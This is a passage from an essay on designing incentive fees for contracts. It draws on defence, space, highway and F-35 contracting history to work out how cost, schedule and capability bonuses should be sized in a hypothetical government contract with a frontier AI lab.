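Months late and points below target count as negative numbers. Suppose the lab spends $2,300m, a 15 per cent overrun, but delivers four months early and beats the capability target by ten points. It loses $90m of fee for the overrun and gains $60m for speed and $60m for capability, so it earns $190m. The project pays $2,490m, which is $330m more than for an on-target result, and gets $400m of extra value, so both sides are better off than if the lab had only met its targets.

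A buyer who forgets to multiply by s can lose a lot of money. If the project offered the lab the full $50m for each month saved, the lab would be willing to spend up to $167m to save one. If it spent $150m, its fee would rise by $5m (the $50m bonus less $45m for the overrun), and the project would pay $155m for a month worth $50m.

### Implied value

A buyer can also apply the rule in reverse, dividing a bonus by the contractor's share to find the value it implies. That value is the most the contractor would spend to earn the bonus. This check works on any existing contract, even if its writers had no value in mind.

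Some technical improvements can be valued by calculation. More reliable weapons cost less to maintain, and the armed forces may need fewer of them, so the value of reliability can be estimated from the savings. The weight of a carrier aircraft is harder to value. A lighter aircraft is easier to launch and recover and may fly further, but somebody has to decide how much that is worth. Hildebrandt suggests that a programme manager who knows the budget well could try out a bonus, work out its implied value and ask whether the programme would pay that much. A project would probably have to value points on a capability index in the same way.

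The implied value of a bonus changes if the contractor's share changes. Assume that the $40m and $280m fee limits in the invented contract apply only to the cost part of the fee. The same $15m bonus then has very different effects at different costs:

| Where the cost stands | Lab's share of the next dollar | Implied value of a month |
|---|---|---|
| $1,600m to $2,343m, either contract type | 30 cents | $50m |
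| Above $2,343m, fixed-price incentive | The whole dollar | $15m |
| Above $2,400m, cost-plus-incentive-fee | Nothing | No limit |

In the last row, the lab could spend another $200m of the project's money to finish a month sooner and collect $15m. If the limits instead applied to the whole fee, a lab that finished the job for $1,600m would already have the $280m maximum and would gain nothing from a faster or better model. The contract should state which part of the fee the limits cover. It could also withhold speed and capability bonuses earned by spending beyond the range in which the two sides share cost.

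A contract with several share ratios raises the same difficulty. Logistics Management Institute's *An Examination of the Foundations of Incentive Contracting* (1968), a study for the Pentagon, recommends pricing delay with the average share between the target cost and the actual cost. The share on the next dollar seems a better guide. Suppose the lab bears 50 per cent of the first $100m of an overrun and 10 per cent after that. At $200m over target its average share is 30 per cent, which again prices a month at $15m. But the lab pays 10 cents of each further dollar, so it would spend up to $150m to save that month.

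### When to put a price on the schedule

Like Hildebrandt, the Logistics Management Institute set the penalty for a delay at the delay's cost to the buyer multiplied by the contractor's share. It recommended this rule only when a delay would do serious harm that the buyer could still tolerate. If a delay hardly matters, the penalty will be too small to outweigh the contractor's reasons for taking longer, such as having the government keep paying its overheads. If a delay would ruin the programme, the Institute preferred to make the date a firm requirement, with damages for missing it, or to hire a second contractor to do the same job in parallel.

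Sometimes the correct penalty is more than a contractor could accept. If each month's delay cost the project $500m, the penalty would be $150m a month, and a lab five weeks late would lose its whole target fee. In such cases, the Institute advised considering parallel contracts and, failing that, negotiating the largest penalty the contractor would accept.

The Institute was sceptical about paying anything for early delivery, because an early prototype may have to be stored for months. The project should be just as sceptical about its own $50m a month for early delivery, since a model that arrives before the project's testers and data centre are ready is worth no more than one that arrives on time. A cost formula also rewards some speed by itself because, as the Department of Defense points out, finishing sooner usually costs less. The Department adds that most incentive contracts cover only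 cost because the value of a saved dollar is obvious.

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's revised Part 16, *Types of Contracts*, delivery incentives should provide for delays that are the government's fault or otherwise beyond the contractor's control. Suppose the project, as the buyer, promises to supply computing and hands it over two months late. If the contract's delivery date isn't extended, the lab loses $30m because of a delay the project caused.

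### Straight lines, steps, caps and all-or-nothing bonuses

A straight-line fee, such as $6m for every point, suits a result whose value to the buyer rises evenly. It also gives the contractor the same incentive to improve at every level of performance. If the fee rises in steps instead, a contractor just short of a step will work hard to reach it, but one that has just passed a step has little to gain until it reaches the next.

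Stepped fees make sense for results counted in whole numbers, such as launch failures. Terms released by the National Reconnaissance Office, the American spy-satellite agency, cover Titan III rockets for the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a crewed military space station that never flew. The contractor's fee rose by $5.4m if no launches failed. It fell by $2.0m if both development launches failed and by $3.4m if a single operational launch failed. The buyer evidently considered one operational failure worse than two development failures, and pricing each combination made that ranking explicit.

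Caps protect the contractor from ruin and the buyer from paying for results it can't use, but the incentive stops once a cap is reached. The C-5A transport aircraft contract of the 1960s, which Belden describes, set a penalty of $12,000 a day for late delivery of each of the first 16 aircraft, up to a total of $11m. If all 16 ran equally late, the contractor would reach the cap after about 57 days, and further delay would add no penalty under this clause.

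The C-5A contract used only penalties for schedule and only rewards, of up to $22.5m, for technical performance. The choice between rewards and penalties matters less than it appears, for the same reason that a target cost means little without the target fee. Paying a lab $15m for each month it delivers before December gives it the same incentive as raising its fee by $90m and deducting $15m for each month it delivers after June, provided it delivers between June and December. A lab offered only penalties will ask for a higher target fee to compensate.

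All-or-nothing bonuses are the riskiest way to structure an incentive. The Department of Defense rules them out for cost, on the principle that the government should never offer an incentive unless it would be glad to see the contractor earn all of it. They are right for a delivery date when a day's delay would destroy most of the product's value, as it may when a satellite has to catch a particular launch.

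The invented project has no such date. Suppose it offered $45m for delivery three months early and nothing for anything less. The amount is correct, because it is three times $15m. But a lab that could easily deliver two months early would earn nothing for it, even though that would be worth $100m to the project. A lab already on course to deliver two months early would spend up to $150m to gain the third month, which is worth $50m.

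Buyers still use them. Training slides from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains Pentagon buyers, list a programme with a fixed fee of 3 per cent and a further 7 per cent for cost, schedule and technical results together, "all or none". Under such terms, a contractor that knew it would miss the delivery date could apparently earn no more fee by controlling costs.

A contract can also pay incentives before final delivery. According to Belden, General Dynamics earned $875,000 for flying the F-111 fighter's moving wings ahead of schedule. The Department of Defense now advises against most interim payments unless the buyer can recover them at the end, because the finished product may still fall short. It makes an exception for satellites and ships, which can take seven or eight years and end in a single delivery.

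### An Air Force contract for seven satellites

Belden sets out the terms of a real space contract from the 1960s without naming the programme. The Air Force was buying seven satellites and shared cost 80/20 with the contractor, whose fee could move up or down by at most $930,000.

The technical part of the fee depended on the share of received commands that a satellite executed. The target was 80 per cent. At 90 per cent the contractor earned an extra $66,429 for that satellite, and at 100 per cent an extra $132,857. It lost the same amounts at 70 and 60 per cent.

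The schedule part had only penalties. There was no penalty for a satellite up to a week late. The penalty was $5,000 in the second week, $10,000 in the third, $15,000 in the fourth and $20,000 in the fifth, and then rose by $20,000 a week until it reached $66,429.

Because the contractor's share was 0.20, dividing each figure by 0.20 gives the implied value:

| Change, for one satellite | Effect on fee | Implied value |
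|---|---|---|
| Executing 90 instead of 80 per cent of commands | $66,429 | $332,145 |
| Each added week of delay, second to fifth week | −$5,000 | $25,000 |
| Each added week of delay, sixth and seventh week | −$20,000 | $100,000 |
| Longest delay that the penalty covers | −$66,429 | $332,145 |

For all seven satellites, the technical fee totals plus or minus $930,000, and the largest late penalty is $465,000. Belden's table gives $900,000 and $456,000, which look like mistakes. The corrected technical figure also matches the $930,000 at stake on cost, which the contractor would lose if it overran by $4.65m. The Air Force had therefore implied that it would pay $4.65m to raise all seven satellites from 80 per cent to perfect.

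The Air Force may well have thought that. The schedule terms are harder to believe, because they imply that the sixth week of delay did four times as much harm as the fifth, and that delay beyond the eighth week did no further harm. The maximum deduction for delay also equals the bonus for reaching 90 per cent. So the contractor earned the same for a satellite that came eight weeks or eight months late and executed 90 per cent of its commands as for one that came on time and executed 80 per cent. Officers should have signed the contract only if they were willing to accept that trade.

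### Equal-fee curves and equal-value curves

A buyer can test the whole formula by comparing pairs of outcomes like this, and a graph makes it quicker. The Logistics Management Institute put cost on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, then drew curves through outcomes that the buyer considered equally good. A buyer can add equal-fee curves to the same graph. If the two sets of curves cross, the contractor can raise its fee by moving to an outcome that is worse for the buyer, which it cannot do if they match.

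The invented contract can be drawn on a graph with extra cost on the horizontal axis and months early on the vertical. The project's equal-value line through the target rises by one month for every $50m. With a bonus of $15m a month, the lab's equal-fee line is the same line. If the project raises the bonus to $25m to show that it is serious about speed, the lab's line rises by one month for every $83m. Any month that costs between $50m and $83m then falls between the two lines, where the lab gains and the project loses.

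The larger bonus also distorts choices that have nothing to do with cost. The next table shows some changes from the on-target result. The second column gives their value to the project less any added cost, before any change in fee. The $25m also applies to each month of delay.

| Change from target | Value less cost | Lab's fee, $15m a month | Lab's fee, $25m a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month early, costs $40m more | +$10m | +$3m | +$13m |
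| One month early, costs $70m more | −$20m | −$6m | +$4m |
| One month early, three points weaker | −$10m | −$3m | +$7m |
| One month late, four points stronger | +$30m | +$9m | −$1m |

With the correct bonus, the fee always moves in the same direction as the project's interest. With the larger bonus, the lab would rush out a weaker model in the third row and, in the fourth, refuse to spend an extra month on a model that would leave the project much better off.

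The last column also describes a lab that is paid the correct $15m for each month saved but gains another $10m outside the contract, perhaps through sales or a lead over its competitors, because it would make the same choices as a lab with a $25m bonus. To correct for this, the project would have to subtract the outside gain and pay only $5m a month. If the outside gain were more than $15m, the project should pay no bonus for speed and would ideally charge for it. Labs are unlikely to disclose their outside gain, but a project that suspects it is large should err towards a small speed bonus.

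This adjustment goes beyond the standard method. According to Hildebrandt, the Pentagon's experts in the 1960s knew that contractors also cared about growth, reputation and future orders. They deliberately left these out of their formulas and concentrated on stating the government's values correctly.

Adding a third dimension makes the graph hard to read, so the Institute drew separate cost and performance graphs for delivery on time, two months late and four months late. For products with several technical features, it first combined them into one score. Its example appears to be a reconnaissance camera, with up to 40 points for availability (the fraction of time it is in working order), 40 for the sharpness of its pictures and 20 for the amount of film it holds. The buyer lists 20 to 40 imaginary cameras, ranks them by total score and checks whether the ranking feels right. If it doesn't,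 the buyer changes the weights and tries again.

In the Institute's ranking, a camera that is available 97 per cent of the time, resolves 60 lines per millimetre and holds 1,100 feet of film scores 51.6 points. One that is available 91 per cent of the time, resolves 90 lines and holds 1,200 feet scores 50.6. The buyer has to judge whether the two are about equally useful. Somebody who plans reconnaissance flights could do that, and would probably find it easier than setting a weight for resolution. A project could test its capability index the same way, by comparing imaginary models with different strengths.

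The Institute and a team from the Air Force Academy tried these curves on more than 20 existing contracts, working with the officials who had helped write them. In every case, the officials concluded that some part of the contract misstated what the government wanted. However, the Institute did not report how large the errors were, and the contracts had not gone through a thorough systems analysis beforehand, which the Institute thought would have made the curves less necessary. It recommended keeping the curves as a planning tool but dropping performance incentives from development contracts, partly because it doubted that contractors respond to such incentives.

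In 1968 the Pentagon opened an office in Los Angeles to review every multiple-incentive contract above $5m, as the Academy team had recommended. Hildebrandt, then an Air Force lieutenant, had co-written the team's 1967 report. The office reviewed 150 contracts in two and a half years and closed around 1972.

Under the codified US Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Structuring multiple-incentive contracts*, a good arrangement should "compel trade-off decisions" among cost, performance and delivery. The revised Part 16 that agencies now follow replaces "compel" with "encourage", which is probably more accurate, since a contractor can always ignore a fee. More importantly, under both versions a buyer must not reward results that cost more than they are worth. A cost share alone does not meet this requirement. With a 30 per cent share, the lab pays $21m of the $70m cost of finishing a month early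 and receives the $25m speed bonus, so it profits even if the month is worth only $50m to the buyer. A bonus no larger than the lab's cost share, s, times the value of the result does meet the requirement, at least while the share stays the same.

### Two answers to complexity: Gemini and the F/A-18E/F

The formula for the invented contract adds its parts together, so a capability point earns $6m whether the model is early or late. But an extra point may be worth less on a late model, because competitors have caught up or the need has passed. NASA faced this problem with Gemini, its two-seat spacecraft of the 1960s. It used the Planned Interdependent Incentive Model, in which the reward for performance depended on the cost and schedule results. Hildebrandt thinks the Gemini contract may be the most complex incentive contract ever used.

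Suppose, as a simplification, that each point above target in the invented contract is worth $20m on time and loses a twelfth of that value for each month of delay. At six months late, a point is worth $10m. A lab that is already six months late could add ten points for $150m without further delay. Under the simple formula, it would gain $60m for capability and lose $45m for cost, so it would go ahead even though the points are worth only $100m to the project. An interdependent formula, which reduces the payment for each point as delay grows, would pay $3m a point. The lab would then gain $30m and lose $45m, so it would rightly decide not to add the points.

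But the penalty for a month's delay now has to depend on capability as well. If the model is 12 points above target, another month of delay costs the project the usual $50m plus $20m of lost value on those points, so the right penalty rises from $15m to $21m. Staff at the lab would have to forecast the model's score before they could work out what a month is worth. With cost limits and a third or fourth measure, even the negotiators might struggle to follow the formula, and an engineer deciding whether to run one more experiment would almost certainly struggle.

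The Navy's F/A-18E/F contract mixed formulas with award fees. Half of the performance fee was for technical results, and formulas based on measurements set 70 per cent of that half, or 35 per cent of the whole performance fee. Officials set the other 65 per cent by judging performance, including programme management and logistics.

The measured items were still numerous, including flight hours between failures, maintenance hours, combat radius, approach speed and the wind needed over the deck for a launch. The Navy measured the aircraft's empty weight at the design review (20 per cent of the weight fee), the first flight (30 per cent) and completion (50 per cent). The contractor earned none of the last portion if the aircraft weighed 30,864 lb at completion, and 90 per cent of it at 30,614 lb. The payment stayed at 90 per cent down to 30,514 lb, then rose to 100 per cent at 30,264 lb and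 120 per cent at 30,064 lb.

If the fee changed linearly between those weights, the contractor earned nine times as much for each pound cut on the way down to 30,614 lb as for each pound cut between 30,514 lb and 30,264 lb. For the last 200 lb, it earned two and a half times as much per pound as in the stretch before. The high initial rate makes sense if the Navy badly wanted the target weight and cared less about further reductions. It is harder to see why the rate should rise again at the end.

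The cost formula made these values less steady still. Hildebrandt gives a simplified version with a target cost of $101 and a target fee of $4:

| Final cost | Contractor's share of the next dollar | Implied value of a $1 performance bonus |
|---|---|---|
| $88.50 to $101 | 40 cents | $2.50 |
| $101 to $105 | Nothing | No limit within this band |
| $105 to $129 | 25 cents | $4.00 |

The cost part of the fee ran from $9 at the low end to −$2 at the high end, and performance could add up to $6. The band without sharing probably reflected uncertainty about the right target cost. But while the cost was in that band, the contractor could spend the Navy's money on reducing weight without losing any fee. Hildebrandt admires the contract but accepts that it follows none of the standard models.

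The judged part had a purpose that no formula could serve. It could make up for costs that a contractor cannot bill, such as the loss to a lab's own products when its best engineers move to the project. Suppose such a move would bring delivery forward by a month, at a loss of $20m to those products and no extra cost to the project. The $15m bonus is too small to persuade it, although the month is worth $50m. For hidden costs of this kind, Hildebrandt derives an award fee equal to the buyer's share of the hidden cost:

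award fee = (1 − s) × hidden cost

His derivation is for work that saves money, but the arithmetic is the same for work that saves a month. The award would be 70 per cent of $20m, or $14m. The lab would make the move because it would collect $29m in total and give up only $20m, and the project would pay $29m for a month worth $50m. The project's officials would have to estimate the $20m themselves. Hildebrandt thinks that government staff who follow a contract closely can often see who is working on it and roughly what that costs the company. A project with its own people inside the lab might be able to do the same, though a lab that knows how the award works has a strong reason to exaggerate the figure.

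The F/A-18E/F approach, with far fewer measures, looks more practical than Gemini's for a first frontier AI contract. One of the programmes in the DAU slides needed seven pages of tables to explain its fee. A short formula for cost, date and capability would let the lab's managers work out the effect of a decision in a few minutes, and the project could test it on a few dozen imaginary outcomes before signing. If the value of a point falls when the model is late, the contract could reflect most of that drop with a single lower rate after a stated date.

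## Whether formula fees have changed what contractors do

Formula fees are designed on the assumption that contractors weigh how each decision affects their fee. It is hard to find out whether they do, because a buyer can see what a job cost and when it finished, but not what the same contractor would have done under a fixed fee.

Comparing contracts can mislead, because buyers do not assign incentives at random. They tend to give contractors a large share of cost on jobs that both sides understand well, and a small share or none on jobs with many unknowns. The well-understood jobs would probably overrun less under any contract, so large shares can coincide with small overruns even if no contractor changed a decision because of its fee.

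An underrun may mean only that the contractor had padded the target. Targets can also hide a real effect. Suppose the lab in the invented contract would spend $2,000m if it bore 10 per cent of the cost and $1,900m if it bore 50 per cent. If both sides foresee this when they set the target, neither version of the contract overruns. A researcher who compared overruns would find no difference, although the larger share had saved $100m.

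### The 1968 review of six studies

The Logistics Management Institute made a similar complaint in its 1968 study. Most earlier researchers had looked at how contracts turned out, and few had asked how the incentive changed the contractor's effort. Many had also studied badly designed contracts from the first years of the Pentagon's push for incentives.

The Institute picked six studies that it considered among the most objective and thorough. They included work by the consultants Booz, Allen and Hamilton for NASA, by a task group of the Defense Science Board and by the economist Frederic Scherer. The Institute reported only points that most of the six supported and none contradicted.

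Most of these points were discouraging. The studies found no significant correlation between share ratios and overruns or underruns, and incentives had given little protection against cost growth. Contractors rarely tried to earn the most profit possible on a single contract. They would give up fee to win follow-on work, protect their reputation, keep scarce engineers or spread their fixed costs over more business. Some also limited their own profits, because a very high profit invited suspicions of padding and the government could take part of it back. Many employees did not know which contract they were working on, let alone its fee formula.

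Managers had personal reasons to care more about growth than about fee. The Institute cited a 1962 study in which executives' salaries were closely related to their companies' sales but very little to profit.

The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because contractors in these studies generally bore a very small part of the cost, perhaps too small to affect their decisions. The Institute put the customary range of share ratios at 98/2 to 70/30. It also said that the findings on overruns and cost growth were inconclusive because both sides were still learning how to use the contracts.

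It therefore continued to support cost sharing and recommended larger contractor shares. It argued that a contractor with more of its own money at stake must be at least somewhat more careful, and that no strong correlation could be expected when other goals came before profit. This is plausible, but by that reasoning almost no result about share ratios could have counted against cost sharing.

The Institute advised dropping performance incentives from development contracts for two reasons. It argued that contractors already cared so much about their technical reputation that a bonus added little. It also argued that little was left to decide once a development contract was running, because contractors chose their staff, budget and technical approach very early, often while still writing their proposals.

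The Pentagon had recently made these early choices more formal. In a phase called Contract Definition, competing contractors studied the possible trade-offs and committed to a preliminary design before the development contract began. Some military staff who had taken part estimated that contractors could afterwards change a product's performance only 10 to 20 per cent as much as before. Contractors could still change the schedule later, because they could speed up work at any time by paying overtime or trying several solutions at once.

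The Pentagon did not take the advice. It had the Institute print a note in the report saying the department had considered the recommendation and planned "no basic changes in policy". The department did accept in the note that buyers had to choose contract types and negotiate incentives very carefully, case by case.

The point about reputation applies well to a frontier AI lab, which has its own reasons to want a capable model. The point about timing applies less well, because although a lab settles a model's size and much of its training data early, it can probably keep training, adjusting and testing the model until shortly before delivery. If the project wants its formula to affect the early choices too, it should publish the formula before the labs bid. The Institute similarly suggested showing bidders in advance how the government would value different combinations of cost, date and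 performance.

The six studies also found that contractors ignored a formula when they discovered that it conflicted with the government's interest. If this were generally true, a badly sized bonus would do the buyer little harm beyond the wasted effort of negotiating it. But a contractor that bears 2 per cent of the cost gives up very little by ignoring its fee. A lab that could earn $15m for each month saved would have more reason to follow the formula, even against the government's interest.

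### Two later Pentagon reviews

Later reviews of defence contracts seem to contradict each other. In 2009 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, concluded that using formula incentive contracts more widely would not improve outcomes. In 2014 the Pentagon reported that these contracts were associated with lower cost growth.

Both could be right. For example, buyers might save formulas for work they can estimate, and for that reason alone formula contracts might overrun by 10 per cent on average and cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts by 30 per cent. The Pentagon's comparison would then be accurate, but moving the fixed-fee contracts to a formula would not reduce their overruns. Alternatively, formulas may work where buyers already use them but would fail elsewhere.

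Comparing contract types can't show which of these is true. That would take similar jobs that got different terms for reasons unrelated to their difficulty. Failing that, a detailed record of what contractors did as their incentives changed would help. Researchers rarely have either for defence contracts, because there are few of them and each is unusual.

### Bonuses and penalties in road building

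Road building provides better evidence, since a state awards hundreds of fairly similar jobs and the days each one takes are easy to count. In *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives*, Lewis and Bajari (2011) studied highway projects that California's transport department awarded between 2003 and 2008. The department awarded some on price alone and others through "A+B" auctions, in which bids were judged on both the price and the number of days the bidder offered.

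The two economists compared otherwise similar contracts and found that the A+B jobs finished 30 to 40 per cent faster. The benefit to drivers was greater than the extra cost to the state. They estimated that moving all the contracts to the best form of A+B would have been worth $1.14bn, or nearly 22 per cent of the contracts' total value.

These effects are large, but the estimates depend on how similar the two groups of contracts were. An A+B auction also gives the winner a reason to finish quickly and helps firms that can work quickly to win. The 30 to 40 per cent figure combines both effects, so a fee formula added to a contract after the contractor has been chosen might achieve less.

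Contractors with strong time incentives seem to have worked quite differently, with rush orders for materials, large crews and round-the-clock shifts. Lewis and Bajari found no difference between the A+B and the ordinary contracts in the number of quality violations the state detected, though working this way could easily have led to worse roads. In this kind of work, a government engineer checks the materials and construction against the design, and the contract penalises poor work. The result is encouraging for buyers who can inspect what they are getting, but it is little evidence about products whose faults an inspector might miss.

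A second study, *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011; published in a journal in 2014), looked more closely at how contractors respond. It covers 466 contracts for bridge and road work in Minnesota from 1996 to 2005. A typical job cost about $1.2m and took 37 working days. The state set a number of working days for each contract and charged a fixed penalty for each day beyond it, based only on the size of the contract. It paid no bonus for finishing early.

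The state's engineers kept a daily diary of each job, recording the hours worked, the weather and any delays. If bad weather or a mistake in the state's design made work difficult, the engineer could decide not to count the day. This let the economists tell whether a contractor was slow or had just been unlucky.

About 11 per cent of the jobs finished exactly on the deadline, 55 per cent finished early and 34 per cent finished late. A penalty of this kind should produce a cluster at the deadline, because the contractor pays no penalty for an extra day before the deadline and a full day's penalty for an extra day after it. Contractors facing rather different problems therefore all have reason to finish on the same day.

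To test whether contractors were adjusting their effort, the economists first predicted how many hours each job should need from facts known at the start. They treated the difference between predicted and actual hours as a surprise. When a job needed more work than predicted, the contractor worked more hours per day. This remained true after the economists allowed for differences between firms and between the state's engineers.

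Contracts with higher penalties relative to their length were also less likely to finish late. The estimates imply that doubling the penalty on an average contract would cut the probability of lateness by around 20 per cent. There was no sign that contractors met their deadlines by persuading engineers to excuse more days. However, engineers could waive penalties once a road was safe to use, and the state collected damages on only 24 per cent of late jobs.

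Lewis and Bajari acknowledge that the penalties did not vary at random, so contractors might have finished on time to protect their reputations rather than to avoid penalties. Lewis and Bajari doubt this, because federal rules leave officials little room to choose a contractor for anything except cost or quality. The daily records are still stronger evidence than a comparison of overruns, because they show contractors changing how they worked partway through a job.

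The clustering of completion dates around the deadline also counts against the reassuring finding from 1968. Many contractors followed the formula and worked to the state's chosen date, even though drivers would have gained from an earlier finish.

The economists then used a model of contractors' costs to simulate other terms. Minnesota's deadlines and penalties were worth about $26,000 on a $1.2m contract, compared with having no time incentive at all. Enforcing every penalty would have more than doubled that gain. Charging the contractor for every day from the start of the job, at 10 per cent of the cost of the delay to drivers, would have raised it to $267,000. Such a charge keeps rewarding speed after the contractor is sure to meet the deadline, just as a straight-line bonus keeps rewarding improvement after an all-or-nothing bonus has been secured. The charge would also have added little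 risk, since the contractor's payments would have had a standard deviation of about $12,000.

Since a road builder bears all its own costs, the rule for sizing a bonus would set the charge at 100 per cent of the harm from delay. The economists simulated 10 per cent partly because the full charge was too far outside their data. Even the $267,000 figure is less certain than the evidence that contractors respond to penalties, because no Minnesota contractor ever got a bonus for finishing early and the economists had to assume how much an early finish would cost.

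### Late F-35s and the bonuses for punctuality

Bonuses for on-time delivery look much less useful when a contractor is waiting for technology that does not work yet than when it knows how to catch up, as a road builder does. Lockheed Martin was waiting for such technology on the F-35 fighter, and *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes what happened.

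The Pentagon buys F-35s in batches called lots. Under the contract for lots 12 to 14, Lockheed could earn part of its on-time bonus for an aircraft delivered up to 60 days late, with the payment shrinking each day. Lockheed delivered aircraft late in lots 13 and 14 but still earned a large percentage of the bonus available for those lots.

A bonus that shrinks with each day of delay works like a daily penalty and gives the contractor a reason to keep a short delay short, although GAO objects to paying any bonus for late aircraft. A more serious problem is that the incentive ended after 60 days. In 2024 Lockheed delivered 110 aircraft, all of them late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023. The next contract, for lots 15 to 17, originally paid a bonus for aircraft up to 75 days late. Under either contract, a typical 2024 aircraft was far too late for another day's delay to reduce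 the bonus.

The main cause of the delays was Technology Refresh 3, a $1.9bn upgrade to the aircraft's computing hardware and software. The design of its core processor was immature, so the supplier delivered too few processors, late and with faults. Test pilots also found that the software did not start up reliably. The final stage of the production line was short of parts, and GAO reports more than 4,000 shortages there in February 2025, about twice the historic average. Lockheed could presumably have managed its suppliers better, but a larger daily bonus probably would not have fixed the problems with the processor.

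When officials saw that Lockheed would not earn the on-time bonus for lot 15, they changed the contract and redirected more than $100m of unearned fee to increase the capacity of Lockheed's software laboratories. More than $100m was spent on repairs and hardware for Technology Refresh 3, a new sensor system and test equipment.

The change gave Lockheed a second chance at a fee it had missed and the government could have kept, though the laboratories and test equipment may well have been worth buying. A formula contract can ban such second chances, as American rules do for award fees. Without a ban, a contractor may reasonably expect to recover a missed bonus in another form, which weakens the incentive from the day it signs.

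The delays also affected what the government would accept. Over 100 finished aircraft might have been left parked at Lockheed's sites, so in July 2024 the programme began accepting aircraft that could not fight. It withheld about $5m for each one and used them for training. By May 2025 it had accepted 174. Officials thought this was less risky than leaving so many aircraft parked in one place, and they may have been right, but it meant accepting fighters that did not meet a basic requirement. A project team that has waited months for an AI model could face similar pressure to accept one that does not meet the minimum requirements.

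Pratt & Whitney, which makes the engines, worked under a different formula that paid fees for passing quality tests and keeping assembly time down, and reduced them for late delivery. All 123 engines it delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 155 days. GAO found that lateness cost the company over $10m across lots 14 to 16, but that its fees for assembly time more than made up for this. It kept between 37 and 78 per cent of the total fee available.

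GAO considers the penalty ineffective. But the late engines had not yet delayed aircraft production, so a modest penalty may have roughly matched the actual harm. If the government thought on-time delivery was important, it should have noticed before signing that a contractor could deliver every engine late and still gain overall.

These figures show that the government paid large bonuses for on-time delivery while deliveries were getting later, and that it changed the terms when the formula was about to pay nothing. Lockheed and Pratt & Whitney might have delivered even later without the incentives, so the figures cannot show whether the incentives affected what they did.

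The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to reconsider how it uses incentive fees in future production contracts. It said it would continue to evaluate the matter but did not identify any new action. GAO replied that continuing past practice was unlikely to produce different results.

### Paying for readiness that did not improve

Separate contracts pay Lockheed to keep the F-35s working after delivery. Their bonuses depended partly on the full mission capable rate, the percentage of time that an aircraft can perform all its missions. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the American fleet's rate fell from 38 per cent in fiscal year 2021 to 25 per cent in 2025.

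Between 2020 and 2023, the F-35 programme office paid Lockheed over $114m of about $269m in fees meant to improve the full mission capable rate and the supply of parts. Both generally stagnated or got worse. Lockheed lost more than half of the available money under the formula, but two features of the contracts made the payments higher than they would otherwise have been.

The targets were low. Lockheed could collect 40 or 50 per cent of the fee for the full mission capable rate by reaching a threshold well below what the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps needed. Programme officials told GAO that Lockheed had a lot of bargaining power and that the services required more than contractors would consider possible. The officials also had to settle on one target for customers with different needs and get the contract signed in time.

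Each quarter, before the programme office calculated the fee, officials also met with Lockheed to correct the measured rates for problems outside the company's control, such as maintenance that the services had put off. In 19 of 39 performance periods, the correction moved the full mission capable rate past a threshold for a higher payment. Similar corrections raised the supply fees.

| Fee, 2020 to 2023 | Paid on adjusted rates | GAO's estimate on unadjusted rates |
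|---|---|---|
| Full mission capable rate | Over $55m | $30m |
| Supply of parts | Over $59m | $30m |
| Total | Over $114m | $60m |

GAO reviewed the paperwork and found that the reasons for the adjustments appeared valid under the contract, so the table is not evidence of cheating. Excusing a contractor for the buyer's own failures is normal and sensible, and Minnesota's engineers did something similar whenever they didn't count a day of bad weather. On the F-35, though, so much depended on the services, the depots and the supply of government-funded parts that the adjustments accounted for nearly half of the payments. Lockheed may have deserved the money for doing its part, but the services still had aircraft that could not perform all their missions.

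The programme office responded by switching to measures that Lockheed controls more directly. In 2024 it offered only one bonus, based on how well stocks of parts at the bases met demand. The target was 77 per cent, down from 82 per cent in 2023. The actual rate in the final quarter of 2023 was 76 per cent. Lockheed earned just over $3m. Officials said the bonus was partly meant to keep the company engaged in negotiations for the next contract, and that the sum was insignificant compared with a contract worth about $1.6bn.

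The contract for 2025 to 2028 pays for quick supply and for reducing the share of aircraft that cannot perform every mission because they lack a part. Lockheed can start to earn the second fee when the share is 38 per cent, and the contract's best level is 24 per cent. The programme's own goal is 15 per cent. Officials expect to reach 24 per cent by 2028 and 15 per cent before 2030. Even the contract's targets depend on the government buying enough spare parts, and if it doesn't, the two sides may adjust the results again.

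The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the DoD's Oversight of Contractor Performance* (2025) criticised the programme office for leaving aircraft readiness out of the contract. The Pentagon rejected the audit's recommendation to tie the incentives to the services' requirements. It said the new supply measures were the best way to hold Lockheed to account, and that it could not change the contract without lengthy negotiations. GAO points out that Lockheed also does much of the maintenance planning and management, for which the new contract has no incentive.

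A fee for readiness rewards or punishes Lockheed for things other people do. A fee for supplying parts is fairer, but Lockheed can earn it even when the aircraft can't fly for some other reason. The buyer in an AI contract would face the same choice between paying for the outcome it wants and paying for what the lab controls.

The fee calculations also contained errors. The written formula for the 2021 to 2023 contract inflated Lockheed's performance. The programme office and Lockheed agreed to use a different one, which reduced the payments by an estimated $3.7m, but nobody documented the change. GAO received three different versions of the spreadsheet that officials used to calculate the fees, and officials blamed the errors on poor version control and copying mistakes. The formula in the invented contract has only four terms, but it would still need one official record of the inputs and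 a signed amendment for any change.

Some of the F-35 record is good. Since 2022, Pratt & Whitney has met its targets for keeping engines in service, after dealing with problems that GAO had raised. GAO does not separate the effect of the fee from that of its own criticism.

The Pentagon gave no formal comments on the 2026 report before publication, but in draft comments it agreed with all three recommendations. One was to ensure that future incentives achieve the performance the Pentagon wants, perhaps by adding penalties, raising the thresholds or dropping performance incentives. The programme office later said publicly that it agreed with the findings, according to Defence Industry Europe's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025*. Its next chance to apply them on a large scale will probably be the contracts that begin in 2029, which officials were preparing to start work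 on.

### The Pentagon's turn towards speed

The Pentagon is putting more weight on delivery dates. Its November 2025 acquisition reforms call for more contract incentives tied to time. An executive order President Trump signed in January 2026 directs the department to have future contracts link contractor executives' bonuses to on-time delivery and higher output instead of short-term financial results.

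One of the oldest objections to formula fees is that managers gain more from growth than from the fee on a single contract, as the Logistics Management Institute believed. Linking executives' pay to delivery answers this objection, because a bonus paid to them personally should get more of their attention. It would also make a badly chosen measure more damaging.

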